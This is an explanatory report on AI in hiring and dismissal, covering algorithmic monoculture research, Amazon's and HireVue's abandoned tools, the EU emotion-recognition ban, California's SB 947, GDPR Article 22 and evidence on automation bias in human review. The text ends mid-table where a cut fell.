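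The first large study of real decisions found less exclusion than the 30% example, but more than chance would produce. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed all ten screenings. Even if each position had independently turned away half its applicants, only about 0.1% would have failed all ten.

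Not all of this excess is error. Someone who concentrates poorly might do badly in many jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predicted performance. They compared their results with those from the made-up applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 companies, whose rejections followed the pattern expected if each company decided independently. That comparison is of limited use because the made-up applicants were similarly qualified by design, and few were weak enough for every employer to reject.

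The pymetrics models differed from one another. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful person passed 52. But passing only put an applicant in the pool that a recruiter might consider, and nobody applies for every job. In a simulation, people applying to a plausible range of positions needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every one below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

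Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to select a quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers' choices had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that language models share biases, which makes some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. The human employers whom Kline and colleagues tested varied much more, so an applicant rejected by a biased company could apply to a fairer one.

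The best reply is that software does not change the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whichever tools employers use. The runner-up at one employer may be the top remaining candidate at the next, even if both use the same ranking. The 30% example avoids this conclusion by assuming a fixed pass mark, so employers can accept more people in total when their tools differ. That assumption is wrong for an employer with three vacancies, but it fits PSG, the recruitment company in the Philippine experiment, which makes an offer to everyone who meets its standard. It also fits the first stage of screening, where pymetrics used a pass mark.

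Even with a fixed number of jobs, shared mistakes affect who gets them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two employers that each hire one person. Each can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that both can buy. Both may prefer the shared ranking, yet the average quality of the two hires can fall when they use it. If the first employer hires the top name on the shared list, the second gets the runner-up from a list with the same mistakes, whereas a separate ranking would have added new information.

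Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied tools can pool more information, but they note that one tool combining many others could do at least as well, if anyone could build it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit to the overall loss in its model and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. Hedden and Raghavan also see advantages in a shared tool, since discrimination may be easier to find and fix, and people who can afford to send more applications gain less from doing so.

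Even a small overall loss can fall repeatedly on the same people. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent tool to change its rankings as people gain skills and experience. At pymetrics, however, applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and the company reused their results for other jobs in the meantime. A person who played badly on one day could be judged on that result for almost a year. Letting people retake the games sooner would reduce that harm while keeping the tool.

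Creel and Hellman also suggest that employers choose at random among equally accurate models. Suppose one model overlooks a good candidate called Juan and another overlooks Alice. If ten employers all use the model that overlooks Juan, all ten reject him. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all ten reject him is about one in 1,000. The employers lose little, because the models are equally accurate. This complicates the earlier advice to average a language model's scores over several runs. Averaging protects an applicant from bad luck at one employer, but when many employers use the same model, it also makes them more likely to reject the same people.

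### Costs that fall on applicants

Employers don't count the time that applicants spend, which on micro1 far exceeded the time that recruiters saved. Some people also abandon recorded interviews. Employers can fairly say that AI interviews give a chance to people whom a recruiter would never have called, often at a time that suits them. Letting applicants choose between a person and AI seems a good way to keep those benefits without forcing anyone to talk to a machine.

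Jabarian and Reshidi's follow-up to the Philippine experiment shows how letting applicants choose their interviewer can hurt the people it is meant to help. Applicants tend to pick the interviewer with whom they expect to do better, so an employer can learn something about them from their choice. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are strong, and 72% of the strong and 84% of the weak choose AI. Overall, 78% then choose AI, which matches the experiment, but the other figures are invented.

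| | Strong | Weak | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI | 360 | 420 | 46% |
| Chose a person | 140 | 80 | 64% |

Two applicants who interview equally well look different if one chose a human interviewer and the other chose AI. An employer that uses this information will favour the first, even if the second chose AI only because they work during the day.

This is why weak applicants in the researchers' model end up worse off once the employer uses the choice. According to Chicago Booth, an employer that ignores the choice loses, because applicants pick the interviewer that suits them and the employer does not correct for this. If the employer uses the choice without applicants realising, it hires much more accurately, and strong applicants benefit too. Once applicants understand that their choice is a signal, the employer and strong applicants gain only slightly. In the simulations,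 combining human and AI screening gave the best overall result.

These results come from a model based on one company's applicants for customer-service jobs, not from a trial in which employers used applicants' choice of interviewer. The same problem could arise wherever applicants can opt out of AI. Asking for a person might suggest confidence, as in the invented example, or it might reveal a disability or a poor internet connection. Chicago Booth suggests that protecting vulnerable applicants may require limits on the use of such data, or assigning interviewers regardless of preference. Assigning interviewers this way would remove the signal, but also the option of a human, which Wang and colleagues' respondents valued.

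## What do bans achieve, and what do they cost?

A ban does an employer little harm if the forbidden technique adds little to its decisions, but more if the employer falls back on people who are slower, less accurate or more biased than the software. Amazon and the interview company HireVue adopted their bans by choice, while the European Union and California imposed theirs by law. None of the four bans seems to have ruled out much of value, mainly because each either targeted something that worked badly or left most automation in place.

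| | What stopped | Main reasons | Likely loss | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, by early 2017 | A tool that scored CVs | Bias against women, poor recommendations | None | Recruiters, and later newer AI tools |
| HireVue, announced in 2021 | Scoring faces in recorded interviews | Public criticism, little added accuracy | Very small, by the company's account | Scoring what applicants said |
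| EU, since February 2025 | Inferring emotions at work from faces, voices or bodies | Weak science, unequal power | Unmeasured, probably small | Other kinds of assessment |
| California, from July 2027 | Sole reliance on software for discipline and dismissal | Errors, lack of human control | Some managers' time | A human check |

### Amazon's CV tool

Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on accounts from five people familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

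The models favoured men without needing data on applicants' sex. Most technical applicants listed the same skills, such as common programming languages, so the models gave those skills little weight and relied more on differences in wording and background. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

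Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the models to treat those terms neutrally. It could not rule out that the models would use other proxies among the thousands of remaining terms, and it had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon's hiring tool is best known for its bias, but it was also bad at picking candidates. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results "almost at random". If so, a lottery would have picked candidates about as well without favouring men, and Amazon lost nothing by giving the tool up. Amazon published no accuracy figures, so this rests on the recollections of anonymous insiders.

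The number of women the tool harmed is also unknown. The insiders said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations.

Amazon kept pursuing automated hiring. It used a much weaker version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one insider said a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity. By late 2022, a leaked memo described another system, Automated Applicant Evaluation, according to the recruitment trade publication ERE (2022). In April 2026, Amazon's cloud business launched a product that interviews applicants by voice and scores them, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). TechTarget reported that the product is based on Amazon's own AI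 hiring systems.

The new product gives recruiters anonymised scores and transcripts without names or CVs, according to Quartz (2026). This removes the kind of evidence that skewed the first tool's results, although transcripts can contain proxies too. A permanent ban on AI in hiring would have prevented the first tool, but also any better successor. It is unclear whether the new product is better, because the launch announcement includes no test of its validity or fairness.

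### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue sells software for asynchronous interviews. In 2018 the software analysed speech and facial expressions, and the company's customers included Unilever and Hilton. Its chief executive at the time, Kevin Parker, told Dastin that automation helped employers look beyond the usual universities. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's methods.

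HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It said that for most jobs facial data were much less closely related to performance than the rest of the assessment, and that its language analysis had improved so much that faces no longer added significant predictive value. The company had a reason to understate the value of a feature it was withdrawing under criticism, but it had earlier had a reason to promote the feature, and it lost a selling point by dropping it.

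A measurement can predict performance by itself and still add nothing to an assessment. Suppose that a score for an applicant's words has a validity of 0.40 and a score for their face has a validity of 0.10. If the two scores are unrelated, the best combination has a validity of √(0.40² + 0.10²), or 0.41. If their correlation is 0.25, perhaps because confident people both speak fluently and smile more, the best combination has a validity of 0.40, the same as the words alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why an employer should ask how much a technique adds to its existing methods before deciding that a ban would make its hiring much less accurate.

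Other video tools have failed in ways that suggest they measured the wrong things. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes tests in which applicants raised their scores by putting on glasses or adding books to the shelves behind them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann consistently got high scores from one tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Banning facial analysis would help with the glasses and the bookshelf, but the high scores for an irrelevant answer may come from a fault in how the tool scores speech, which that ban would not fix.

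HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis applied to every employer that used its assessments, so none of them could keep the feature. Competitors could still sell facial analysis wherever the law allowed it.

### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act gives two main reasons: the systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students have little power to refuse them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

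The Act has an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines, published two days after the ban took effect, interpret this exception narrowly, so an employer cannot rely on it to monitor general wellbeing, stress or burnout. The Act also does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that detects when a pilot or driver is tired.

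In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment, so the ban on emotion recognition also covers job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle what the Act means. But the imbalance of power that justifies the ban is at least as great for applicants as for employees.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. An AI interview may still transcribe an answer and score its content. Software may not infer anxiety from an applicant's tone of voice, but the ban does not stop it from inferring anxiety from a transcript. That inference could be just as inaccurate. An employer that wants to avoid unsupported guesses about character therefore has to go further than the EU requires and ask for evidence that each score predicts performance.

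Nobody seems to have measured what European employers lost from the ban on emotion detection. The loss is probably small, given the weak science and HireVue's experience. The UK has no equivalent ban, yet the ICO found no emotion detection among the employers it questioned. The European ban also makes exceptions where a mistake could injure someone, and it still lets employers ask workers how they feel.

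California has adopted a related rule restricting workplace surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reported that some nurses had complained that automated systems rated their tone of voice with patients.

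### California's first attempt

California's best-known proposed ban targeted a use of AI rather than a technique. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. According to the National Law Review, it would also have required employers to give employees and job applicants written notice about AI's role in employment decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies urged a veto because the bill covered employers of every size and even low-risk tools.

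Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, he accepted that unregulated use could harm workers but called the notice requirements "unfocused" because they applied to any business using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a rule against using customer ratings as the main input, saying ratings could help employers reward good workers. He wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding to them.

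After the veto, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It drops the earlier bill's requirements to notify applicants and to notify employees before using a tool, as well as its limit on customer ratings. The veto therefore led to a narrower law, and job applicants lost the most from the change.

### What SB 947 requires

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement and that materially affects people. Suppose a warehouse uses such software to track productivity, and the software recommends dismissing a worker.

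1. The employer may not dismiss the worker on the system's output alone.
2. If it relies primarily on that output, a person must corroborate the decision. The person may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses.
3. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
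4. When the employer tells the worker about the dismissal, it must also give them a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must explain that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, name a human contact and state that retaliation is illegal.
5. The worker can ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used.

Employers also may not use these systems to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and courts can award further remedies. Once the Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it either followed the rules or did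 not rely primarily on the software. Workers cannot sue under the law, because legislators removed that right before the final vote. A union contract can waive the law if it provides other protection from algorithmic management, and some federal aviation and defence work is exempt.

The second step is weaker than it appears. The June 2026 version of the bill would have required a human reviewer to investigate independently, but the final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer would notice this mistake by watching the video, but would confirm it if they only checked that the penalties added up correctly.

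The June version also covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, which is how delivery and taxi apps stop people from working. The final law protects employees. Its human check does not cover pay, promotion or work schedules, though these can also affect someone's livelihood.

SB 947 does not cover hiring either, so an employer may still let software reject every applicant without breaking the bill's rule on sole reliance. Other California rules do apply to applicants, including the privacy agency's, which businesses must follow from January 2027. AB 1018, a broader bill that would cover hiring, was still waiting for a vote in the state Senate at its last recorded action on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026).

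### The objections from business

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that SB 947 would raise costs for employers and consumers, and that even the smallest firms could face expensive lawsuits over any misstep. It also predicted that the law would discourage the development of tools that reduce bias. These objections, recorded in June, were to a stricter draft. The bill no longer gives workers a right to sue, and its main duties now apply only to discipline and dismissal, which addresses much of the complaint about cost.

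The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, wrote to McNerney in August, after most of those changes. It complained that one dismissal could fall under several sets of California rules with different definitions. The privacy agency's rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and the agency had rejected a broader test. SB 947 also applies when a person decides but relies "primarily" on software, and it gives employers no test for when reliance becomes primary.

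The strongest objection is that "relied primarily" is vague. If a manager dismisses someone after reading a productivity score, two customer complaints and a supervisor's note, two careful employers could disagree about whether the manager relied primarily on the score. A cautious employer can corroborate every such decision and send the notice, though some of those checks will be unnecessary. A less cautious employer can decide that it never relied primarily on the score and skip the notice, and the worker may never find out.

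The claim about tools that reduce bias has some force for bias audits. Employers that lack data on their workers' ethnic origin sometimes estimate it from names and addresses to check whether a system treats groups differently. The rule against inferring protected status has no explicit exception for such checks, although a lawyer could argue that an analysis used only for auditing falls outside the law's definition. Employers can avoid the problem by asking workers to volunteer the information, as many already do.

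No one has yet measured what compliance costs, but dismissals are rare enough that employers can afford to have a person review each one. Consider an employer with 1,000 workers that dismisses 50 of them and receives 10,000 job applications each year. Spending an hour on each dismissal would take 50 hours, while spending just five minutes on each application would take about 833 hours. This difference may justify stricter rules for dismissal than for hiring, and it helps explain why a similar rule for applicants would meet more resistance.

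The law may not change many decisions. Its supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing site, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. If the survey is roughly right, most employers already involve a person, and for them the notice and the right to see a description of the data may matter more than the ban.

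### When a ban is cheap and when it is expensive

Little was lost in the Amazon and HireVue cases because the software added little. Banning a tool that works loses more, and how much depends on what replaces it. Suppose an employer uses an AI interview with a validity of 0.42 to select the top-scoring 10% of applicants. That is the average validity of structured interviews by people, but it is only an assumption here because nobody has shown that AI interviews reach it. If scores follow a normal curve, those selected score, on average, 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the validity gives their expected performance.

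| Method after the ban | Validity | Expected performance of those selected, in standard deviations above the average applicant | Loss from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview by a person | 0.42 | 0.74 | None |
| Ability test | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Unstructured interview by a person | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

An employer that replaces the AI with structured interviews by trained people hires just as effectively, but spends more time. Giving 10,000 applicants a 15-minute interview takes 2,500 hours. Many employers would instead skim the CVs and interview only a few applicants, so the ban would also lower the quality of their hiring.

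The same ban can also make hiring less fair. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, recruiters were less accurate than the AI and shortlisted fewer women and minorities. An employer with similar recruiters would make its hiring both less accurate and less fair by banning the AI. A ban would do much less harm at an employer whose recruiters already use structured questions and treat groups equally, and it might improve hiring there if the software were as poor as Amazon's.

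The effect of a ban also depends on how many people an employer hires. At the rates in the Philippine experiment, a company with 40,000 applicants and unlimited vacancies would have about 400 fewer people start work if it banned AI interviews. An employer with only a few vacancies might still fill them all.

A narrow ban usually limits these losses. The EU prohibits one inference and leaves employers free to use transcripts, tests and structured questions, while California lets employers keep the software but adds a person to the process. If the evidence against a tool concerns only one of its features, as it did with facial analysis, banning the whole tool gives up its other features without adding protection. The bias in Amazon's models ran through the terms they used for scoring and couldn't be separated out, so abandoning the models made more sense than removing one word at a time.

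### Do bans push AI out of sight?

Critics of bans sometimes argue that employers will keep using the forbidden tools and stop admitting it. Employers do have an incentive to hide their use. A manager can paste a worker's file into a general-purpose chatbot, ask whether to dismiss the worker, and present the answer as their own judgement. Under SB 947, an employer also avoids having to send a notice if it calls the software a minor influence.

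But employers' use of AI was hard to detect before these bans. Amazon's project began in 2014, and the public learned of it in 2018 only because insiders talked to a reporter. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union acknowledged then that suing over automated hiring could be very difficult, since applicants might never know an employer had used it. After California passed its new laws, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's federation of labour unions, said nobody knew all the places where companies used AI. Tech Times UK reported that a separate bill to make employers disclose their use of AI had failed in committee earlier in the year.

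Disclosure rules do not reliably reveal the use of AI either. In 2025 New York began asking employers to say, in the mass-layoff notices they must file with the state, whether AI was a reason for the layoffs. After a year, not one notice had cited AI, according to Giella. Yet employers across the United States publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026. The two figures cover different places and kinds of announcement, and the employers reporting in New York may have had other reasons for their layoffs. Still, the complete absence suggests that some employers avoid admitting AI's role even when the law does not prohibit it.

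The critics' claim is untested, because no study has compared hidden use before and after a ban. How easily an employer can hide a forbidden use probably depends on whom the ban binds. The EU bans selling emotion recognition for workplaces as well as using it there, and a vendor cannot easily advertise an illegal product. HireVue removed facial analysis for all its customers at once. SB 947 binds only employers, so vendors can still sell the same software, and enforcement depends on finding out how a manager reached a decision. The Labor Commissioner can demand proof from the employer, but only after someone suspects that software was involved.

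The penalty may be too small to make up for that difficulty. If corroborating a dismissal takes an hour and costs $55, an employer that skips the check saves money on average whenever its chance of paying the $500 penalty is below 11%. Possible damages and legal fees raise the risk, and most employers do not decide on expected cost alone. Larger penalties would help only if workers or inspectors could find out what happened. Requiring employers to keep records of each automated recommendation and the reviewer's reasons would make that easier.

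## Does human review keep the gains and prevent the harms?

A human reviewer can correct a hiring tool's mistakes, but many reviewers just agree with the tool. In one large experiment, people who saw biased AI recommendations showed almost the same bias in the applicants they chose. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better when they checked the AI's suggestions and then searched for candidates themselves, but this uses up some of the time that AI was meant to save.

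Human review is the usual compromise between banning AI and fully automating decisions. In a 2024 survey by the CV-writing site Resume Builder, 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. The true figure may be higher, since the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that many UK employers wrongly believed a person was making their decisions.

### How much a person must do under the law

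Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An employer can avoid these limits by having a person decide, so the protection Article 22 gives depends largely on how much that person has to do.

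The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted the article in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and lenders used the scores to decide whom to lend to. The court held that SCHUFA itself made an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects, as the law firm Bristows explains in Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

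By the same reasoning, a vendor's score could count as the hiring decision if an employer rejects nearly everyone below a certain mark, even when a recruiter formally approves each rejection. The case was about credit, so it does not settle how heavily an employer must rely on a score for it to count as the decision. But DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for other people to make.

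The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with rules that now allow most significant decisions to be fully automated if people can, among other things, ask for human intervention. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

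These safeguards apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count, and in March 2026 the ICO began consulting on new guidance. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths and LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, advises that a competent person should carry out a meaningful review in good time and that a token check is not enough.

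The UK rule gives employers a reason to describe their review as meaningful, because the special safeguards then no longer apply, although other data protection duties do. In the US, California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate some dismissals, and Colorado law provides a right to human review. None of these rules helps an applicant or worker much if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends.

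### How closely people follow biased recommendations

The main reason to expect such approval is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency makes people adopt an AI's racial bias. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview.

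Four of the CVs were about equally good. Two belonged to white men and two to men from one other group, either Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants could tell the men's race or ethnicity from their names and club memberships. The fifth applicant lacked the right qualifications. Anyone who left him out had to choose three of the other four, either two white men and one man from the other group or one white man and two from the other group.

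Participants made four such choices, the first without AI and the others with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers produced these recommendations themselves. They copied the moderate bias from three real language models, which favoured white applicants, and reversed it for some participants. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

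| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often people chose mostly white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

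Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference. With moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted a little, but still followed the AI in about 90% of choices, and in about 85% for low-paid jobs.

Participants were also poor judges of how much the AI influenced them. Among those who said its recommendations had not been important to their decisions, severe bias shifted choices by four percentage points on average when it fitted common stereotypes about race and status, and by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find a familiar bias easier to notice. Previous experience of hiring made no measurable difference.

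Training might help, but the evidence is weak. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations, like those in many workplace courses, appeared to make choices that were about 13 points less stereotyped. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer should not count on such a course to make its reviewers independent.

The experiment may exaggerate how readily professional recruiters would follow an AI's recommendations. Participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and no real job depended on their choices. The four good CVs were designed to be equally strong, so participants could use the AI to break a tie. The results do not show whether people would accept a clearly weaker applicant because an AI recommended him. In 345 of 2,300 trials, participants picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. Many of them were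 probably not reading carefully, and the researchers excluded these trials.

More careful reading would have solved only part of the problem. A single shortlist of two white men and one Black man looks unremarkable, and the bias becomes visible only across many shortlists. So a recruiter who checks one file at a time can catch an overlooked qualification but is unlikely to notice that the software favours one group.

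Reviewers may also pay less attention when the software is good. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better of two CVs 96% of the time. A reviewer who always agreed with it would be wrong only four times in 100, but would have to read all 100 pairs to find those mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which some recruiters seemed to be "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when using high-quality AI, but lower-quality AI helped the experienced recruiters.

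### When people overrule a good test

When a reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer may be wrong. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they liked.

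The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker in these jobs stayed only 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired before it, so human discretion did not cancel the test's benefit.

But the benefit was smaller where managers often overruled the ratings. For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. The exception rate is the total divided by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose four green, four yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow is hired ahead of the other two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both reds and one yellow would make 18, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 18, or 11%.

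The average exception rate was 22%, across 445 managers and 91,000 hires. Managers with a rate one standard deviation above average hired people whose stays were 6–7% shorter. The difference between workplaces was larger. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at workplaces with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at workplaces with a rate one standard deviation higher.

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed. They looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over for someone with a worse rating but who were hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found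 no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers, though they had output figures for only about a quarter of hires.

The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellows hired after every green had turned the job down. The result still held when the researchers considered only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. A manager's judgement may be worth more for complex work, or when the manager will supervise the person hired, which these managers generally did not. The study measured how long people stayed, not fairness, so it cannot show whether some exceptions corrected an injustice.

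This gives employers a reason to track how overrulings turn out, but not necessarily to forbid them. A mistaken exception also does less harm at the screening stage, where it leads to an unnecessary interview instead of a poor hire.

### When recruiters search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit the job. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or ignore. Their screens hide candidates' names, photos and sex.

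The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means women were less likely than men to be contacted. To assess the AI alone, the researchers calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the people at the top of its list.

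| Method | Women's contact rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and also searched | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Using both methods gave the most equal result, but recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the AI's list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs involved.

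A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. In the 37,070 cases where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. Human review narrowed the gap there but did not close it. The ratio was also higher among people whose CVs recruiters had examined more closely. This fits with attention making selection fairer, but the researchers did not vary how much attention recruiters paid.

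More equal contact rates do not necessarily mean better choices, because the calculation compares everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the job. Jobindex also rarely learns who gets hired, but it does know who replied with interest. Vacancies with more equal lists had, if anything, slightly more positive replies, so on that limited measure, fairness did not reduce the quality of the recruiters' work.

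These recruiters probably resisted the AI's bias better than Wilson and colleagues' participants because they could search the database independently and compare the AI's list with what they found. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could contact people the AI had not suggested. Participants in the American experiment had only five CVs, with the AI's advice beside them.

### AI designed to make reviewers fairer

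If people follow AI so readily, an employer could try to use that influence to reduce bias. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia tested this with HR professionals choosing between disabled and non-disabled candidates. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes one experiment with 238 participants, who chose equally qualified disabled candidates only 34% of the time in complex hiring decisions, against a neutral rate of 50%. The gap was much smaller in simple decisions, perhaps because people rely more on stereotypes when a choice is demanding.

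The researchers compared a standard AI tool with an "inclusion-focused" one, which prompted people to concentrate on the skills the job required and flagged fairness issues. The second tool reduced bias in both simple and complex decisions, and in some cases nearly doubled how often participants chose disabled candidates.

In some scenarios the tool overcorrected, and participants chose disabled candidates more than half the time. Recouvreur does not specify whether these were the complex decisions, but they may have been, because nearly doubling a rate of 34% would bring it well above 50%. An employer that uses such a tool should therefore check whether its recruiters now favor or disfavor disabled candidates. Prompting recruiters to look at evidence of skill is also easier to defend than recommending people because they are disabled, since the recruiter can still decide either way.

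### Where the time saving comes from

The employer in the earlier example has 1,000 applicants and 100 interview places. A recruiter who spends three minutes reading each file needs 50 hours. If AI ranks the applicants and the recruiter spends 20 seconds approving each result, the job takes about 5.6 hours. At $55 an hour, the employer saves about $2,400.

All of that saving comes from recruiters reading less. Some of the reading was needed only to rank applicants, which the software now does. But recruiters were also supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and the employer has cut their reading time by 89%, from three minutes per file to 20 seconds. In that time a recruiter can look at a score and a job title, but is unlikely to notice that the software has misread someone's work history. Going back to three minutes would restore the safeguard but eliminate the time saving.

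Quick approval saves less time if recruiters were already hurrying. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate's CV, to match the pressure of real screening. At that speed, reading 1,000 CVs takes about 17 hours, so quick approval saves only 11.

The employer can keep much of the saving by reading fewer files properly instead of glancing at all of them:

| Method | Files read for three minutes | Time |
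|---|---|---|
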